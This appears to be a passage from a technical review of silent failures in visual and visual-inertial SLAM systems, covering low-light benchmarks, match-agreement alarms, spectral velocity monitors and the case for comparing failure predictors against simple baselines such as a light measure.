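The division between old and new systems isn't absolute. ORB-SLAM2 had the lowest median error of the three systems on unaltered KITTI drives (8 metres), but on one drive it returned a path off by 518 metres. *Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage* (2026) reports that ORB-SLAM3 repeatedly lost track on one drone recording but kept a single, badly distorted map on others. DROID-SLAM drifted over large areas without any identifiable moment of failure.

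The type of alteration also changed which learned tracker seemed better. DPVO had the lower error in 30 of 43 comparisons that ignored depth, and DROID-SLAM in all 33 that used it. Thomas and colleagues also compared the trackers on real drives. DROID-SLAM did better in rain and in winter, as it had under the combined alterations. On a cloudy evening, however, DPVO's error was 11 metres lower, although DROID-SLAM had done better on the artificial version. Changing an image's brightness and contrast does not reproduce the effects of headlights, automatic exposure or motion blur, so a failure predictor trained on artificially darkened images might learn the wrong warning signs.

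The artificial tests used one route and one run per condition, and the real drives followed different routes, so the results are better evidence of how these systems fail than of how often they fail.

### What happens to predictors trained on lost tracking

Some failure predictors learn from the moments when a SLAM program loses track. *Deep introspective SLAM* (2022), for example, uses reinforcement learning to avoid tracking failures. The artificial runs of Thomas and colleagues would have supplied no tracking failures to learn from if the SLAM program was DPVO or DROID-SLAM. A predictor trained on those runs could get a perfect score by rating every image as safe, even where the estimated path was 100 metres off.

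*SHARE* (2026) instead labels each frame with the size of the position error of a SLAM system used with augmented-reality headsets. Its predictor uses the camera image, the layout of the matched points and numbers describing the state of the SLAM system, so it has some information about the map and earlier estimates that the image alone lacks.

Position error is also a flawed label, because errors accumulate. If a program makes a 2-metre mistake at frame 500 and then tracks perfectly, every later frame is labelled with a 2-metre error, even though nothing is wrong with those images. Labelling only the error added in each frame would fix this but hide slow drift. An error of 1 millimetre per frame looks negligible, but it adds up to 10 metres over 10,000 frames if it is always in the same direction. A predictor probably needs labels that measure error over several lengths of time.

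IV-SLAM trains on reprojection errors, so it doesn't need lost tracking to get labels. But Rabiee and Biswas used a lidar check that discards frames in which the estimated position is clearly wrong, so the worst silent failures would supply no labels here either.

Thomas and colleagues point out that the learned trackers' confidence weights were not trained to give the probability that the whole path is right, so they are not a ready substitute. Cioffi and Scaramuzza found that DROID-SLAM's flow network assigned high confidence even to dark or textureless regions. In one dark simulated scene this confidence seems to have been justified, because ORB-SLAM3's error fell by 55% when it used the network's matches and weights. Two studies in much darker conditions had worse results.

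### Noctif3R and the monitor that did no better than chance

In *NOCTIF3R*, Chauhan, Abhang and colleagues (2026) compared their own low-light SLAM system, Noctif3R, with eight others. They created nine test cases by adding realistic sensor noise to images of three scenes, at 10, 32 and 100 times the energy of the image.

The test for a useless path compared its error with that of a system that always places the camera at the centre of its true path. For a straight 12-metre walk, that system's error is about 3.5 metres. A run counted as tracked if it produced enough positions and its error was below 75% of this value, or 2.6 metres for the 12-metre walk. A run that did not count as tracked but covered at least 75% of the frames was a silent failure. The remaining runs were loud failures.

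| System | Tracked | Silent failure | Loud failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC3R-SLAM | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| DPV-SLAM | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Noctif3R | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| π³ | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| CUT3R | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| VGGT-SLAM | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| DROID-SLAM | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| ORB-SLAM3 and DSO (each) | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The two hand-written systems, ORB-SLAM3 and DSO, produced nothing. The learned systems other than Noctif3R failed silently in 40 of their 54 runs.

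An even clearer example came from a walking robot's video that was almost entirely black after about the first second. DROID-SLAM and DPV-SLAM still produced a position for all 1,178 frames. Because the robot had walked out and back, one possible check was whether the estimated path returned to its start. By this check, DROID-SLAM did better on the black video, where the gap between start and finish was 4% of the path length, than on a video of the same room with the lights on, where it was 9.5%.

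Noctif3R stopped giving positions when the light went out. It calculates the share of pixels in a new frame that have a reliable match in a reference frame, and gives no position if the share is below 5%. It resumes only after a 30% match with a stored frame, so it rarely recovers. In one scene, it lost 43 of 63 positions because of a single match of 4.99%. When Chauhan and colleagues accepted less certain matches, the share of frames with a position rose from 28% to 96% and the number of tracked cases from three to six. However, every setting that achieved this also caused between two and four silent failures.

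They also tested a "competence monitor", meant to predict silent failures in systems without such a check. It met none of the three criteria they had set in advance. In the nine dark cases its AUROC was 0.500, the same as guessing. It also took 60 to 100 times as long to run as a simple measure of the available light, which took 1.7 milliseconds and predicted failure better.

The paper describes this test in one sentence and doesn't specify what input the monitor used. If the reported cost refers to time, the monitor took roughly 100 to 170 milliseconds, which would fit a neural network that compares images. The paper also says that the "off-the-shelf-matcher route is closed", which suggests that the monitor relied on an existing image-matching network. Such a network may find almost nothing to match when noise swamps the image. Its score would then be equally poor whether or not the SLAM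 system was tracking, whereas a measure of light level can at least distinguish a dark image from a darker one.

A monitor that reads only images also has to give EC3R-SLAM and DROID-SLAM the same score, although EC3R-SLAM tracked five of the nine cases and DROID-SLAM tracked none. The light measure has the same limitation, and the paper doesn't report its AUROC, so it may have been only slightly better than chance. The paper also doesn't specify whether the monitor had learned from examples of failure. The monitor's result is a reason to test other predictors in darkness, but weak evidence that they would fail.

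### When agreement is the warning sign

*Confidently Lost* (November 2026) explains one way a learned system can fail silently. It examines MASt3R-SLAM, whose network takes two images and estimates a 3D point for every pixel. The network estimates the same surface from both views, so the program can check whether the two estimates agree. The statistic g is the share of pixels for which they agree to within 10 centimetres, and m is the share that also pass a confidence test.

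MASt3R-SLAM uses m for two decisions. It adds a reference frame to the map when m falls below 0.333, because a low value normally means the camera has moved on. When it loses tracking, it accepts a stored frame as a match if m is above 0.30. In good light, m is about 0.4 and both rules work.

In near-darkness, m rose to about 0.7. As a result, the program added only seven reference frames on one recording of 1,605 frames, while reporting a normal frame rate and no errors. On another recording, the inflated m made it accept 497 of 543 candidate matches after it had lost its position. A comparison with the known camera positions showed that 97% to 100% of the accepted pixel matches were wrong in the dark, about the same as for randomly paired pixels, compared with at most 1.5% in good light.

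The agreement didn't come from the scene. Two images of coarse random noise gave a g of 0.936, almost the same as the 0.935 from a real pair of dark images. This is a serious problem for any method that treats consistency between views as a sign of accuracy. UfM\* is one such method, although it compares depth maps that a network has estimated separately.

High agreement can therefore serve as an alarm with almost no overhead. The paper tested this on 66 runs, 11 of which had failed. Failed runs tended to have a higher g than working ones (AUROC 0.95), and a threshold of 0.65 caught nine of the 11 failures without a false alarm. But the threshold came from the same 66 runs, many of which repeated a recording with different settings.

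On a robot with a different camera, a dark walk that the system mapped successfully had a g of 0.72, which would have set off a false alarm. The normal level of g depends on how the camera turns light into an image. With unprocessed sensor data, g ranged from 0.56 to 0.74 in successful runs and from 0.60 to 0.77 in lost ones, so no threshold could separate them. Converting one such recording to ordinary 8-bit images, which lifts the shadows and rounds brightness to fewer levels, turned a loud failure into a silent one.

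Dividing g by its value in good light didn't solve the problem, because the ratio reached 1.63 in working runs and failures began at 1.65. The paper recommends recording g's normal values for each camera and treating a rise above them as a warning. On the robot, g rose above its normal values only on the two darkest of four routes.

The map can be wrong even when g is normal. With weights adapted to low light, g fell to 0.371 on the 1,605-frame recording, well within the normal range, but 97% of the accepted matches were wrong. In a further test, the program switched to these weights when the alarm went off. The number of reference frames rose from 7 to 187, as it would in a recovery, but the path error was 1.27 metres in a room of about 3 by 4 metres. The alarm also came late, 10 seconds into the recording, because the program calculates g only when it adds a reference frame, and the failure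 had nearly stopped it from adding any.

The two low-light studies seem to disagree about match statistics, since Noctif3R's safety check uses almost the same quantity as m. The network weights probably explain the difference. On the 1,605-frame recording, m was 0.73 with the standard weights and 0.22 with the low-light weights that Noctif3R also uses. A low value is therefore a sensible reason to stop when using the low-light weights, even though a high value is the danger sign with the standard ones. Even outside low-light conditions, meeting a minimum match share doesn't guarantee that a match is correct. In the high-altitude drone study, MASt3R-SLAM wrongly accepted a pair of images taken 191 metres apart, with a match share about twice the required minimum.

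These analyses reveal failures that a single accuracy score would hide. The usual path error for the seven-frame map, for example, would not show that most of the recording was missing. But the two studies share an author and a base system, and most of their evidence comes from a few rooms and scenes in extreme darkness. Noctif3R's clean record also depended on processing only every eighth frame. When it processed every frame, four of 44 runs failed silently. The studies show that silent failure happens in current systems, but not how often it would happen to a delivery robot in a lit building.

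### Detecting failure from jitter in the velocity

Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026), in *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot*, monitor a system using only its output. Their method applies to systems that combine an IMU with another sensor. When measurements from the two conflict, the estimated velocity tends to jump back and forth as the system tries to reconcile them. A drone's real velocity mostly changes more slowly, so these rapid jumps stand out.

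The method takes the velocity estimates from the last second and uses a Fourier transform to measure how much they vary at each frequency. It then adds up the power above a cut-off frequency, such as 10 cycles per second, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. It needs no images, network activations or failure predictor.

Lanegger and colleagues tested it on 23 minutes of outdoor drone data with three systems, one based on a camera, one on a lidar and one on a radar. They had no accurate record of the true path, so whenever two systems agreed on the velocity and the third differed by more than 0.2 metres per second, they labelled the third as faulty. They labelled unclear sections by hand. This gave about 17 minutes of healthy estimates and 1.5 minutes of faulty ones.

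| System | Tuned with labelled failures: alarms that were right | Failures caught | Tuned with healthy data only: alarms that were right | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and IMU | 71% | 60% | 84% | 45% |
| Lidar and IMU | 84% | 58% | 86% | 57% |
| Radar and IMU | 61% | 51% | 58% | 53% |

Only about 8% of the labelled time was faulty, so random alarms would have been right about 8% of the time. The healthy-data version is more practical because a builder can record normal flights without waiting for failures. However, both versions were tuned and tested on the same data.

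On a separate flight with a known path, the method classified the camera system's condition correctly 85% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the system was healthy, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right that often. More usefully, both times the camera system began to go badly wrong, the rapid variation increased and the true position left the range allowed by the system's own uncertainty. False alarms occurred around take-off, probably because the system had not finished calibrating its IMU.

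The method misses smooth drift, which explains why it caught fewer than half of the camera system's failures when tuned on healthy data. Smooth drift may also be common in the learned trackers that Thomas and colleagues tested, which used a single camera with no IMU. Spectral analysis is therefore an alternative to learned prediction mainly for drones and other robots that already combine a camera with an IMU. It also detects trouble only after the estimate has started to jitter, whereas an image-based predictor can act before the SLAM program uses a bad feature. Lanegger and colleagues didn't compare the two on the same flights.

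### Whether a predictor should have to beat a light meter

A learned predictor takes computing time, training data and maintenance, so a builder should know what it adds to a measure that needs almost none of these. Such measures have long been used in this field. *PROBE* (2017) used signals such as local texture, blur and the rotation measured by an IMU to predict how badly a program would track image features.

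Without a simple baseline, a failure monitor's accuracy can be misleading, as research on robots that carry out tasks shows. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a monitor with a clock that raised an alarm after a set number of steps. Successful attempts ended as soon as the robot finished, while failed ones often ran to the time limit, so a long attempt was likely to be a failure. The clock matched or beat the monitor's accuracy on four of five tasks, and on one the clock scored 0.971 and the monitor 0.712. When the score also rewarded early alarms, the clock never did significantly better than the monitor, which suggests that the monitor was detecting something useful. In image classification, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that none of the common methods beat the classifier's own confidence across a range of realistic failures.

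The choice of test conditions can also favour the simple measure. Chauhan and colleagues varied the amount of light, so a light measure was bound to be a strong competitor. It would give no warning about a well-lit, polished floor, so a predictor that does worse than a light measure in the dark may still be useful in bright conditions. Rabiee and Biswas make a similar point about image entropy, a measure of texture. It can detect blank or blurred images but misses the crisp corners of a moving shadow, which they have seen cause SLAM failures.

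It therefore makes sense to require a predictor to improve on simple measures, and to test this on recordings that include the failures it is meant to catch. A builder could train a small model on brightness, blur, texture and the number of matches, then check how much adding the predictor's score improves it. The builder should set the smallest worthwhile gain in advance. In a second test, Li and colleagues set a target gain of 0.02 in AUROC beforehand, but camera data gave a gain of only 0.0035 over the robot's own state and actions.

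A robot can also combine a fast check with a learned predictor. The check takes under 2 milliseconds and can reject nearly black frames, so the predictor evaluates only frames bright enough to contain a reflection or a moving shadow.
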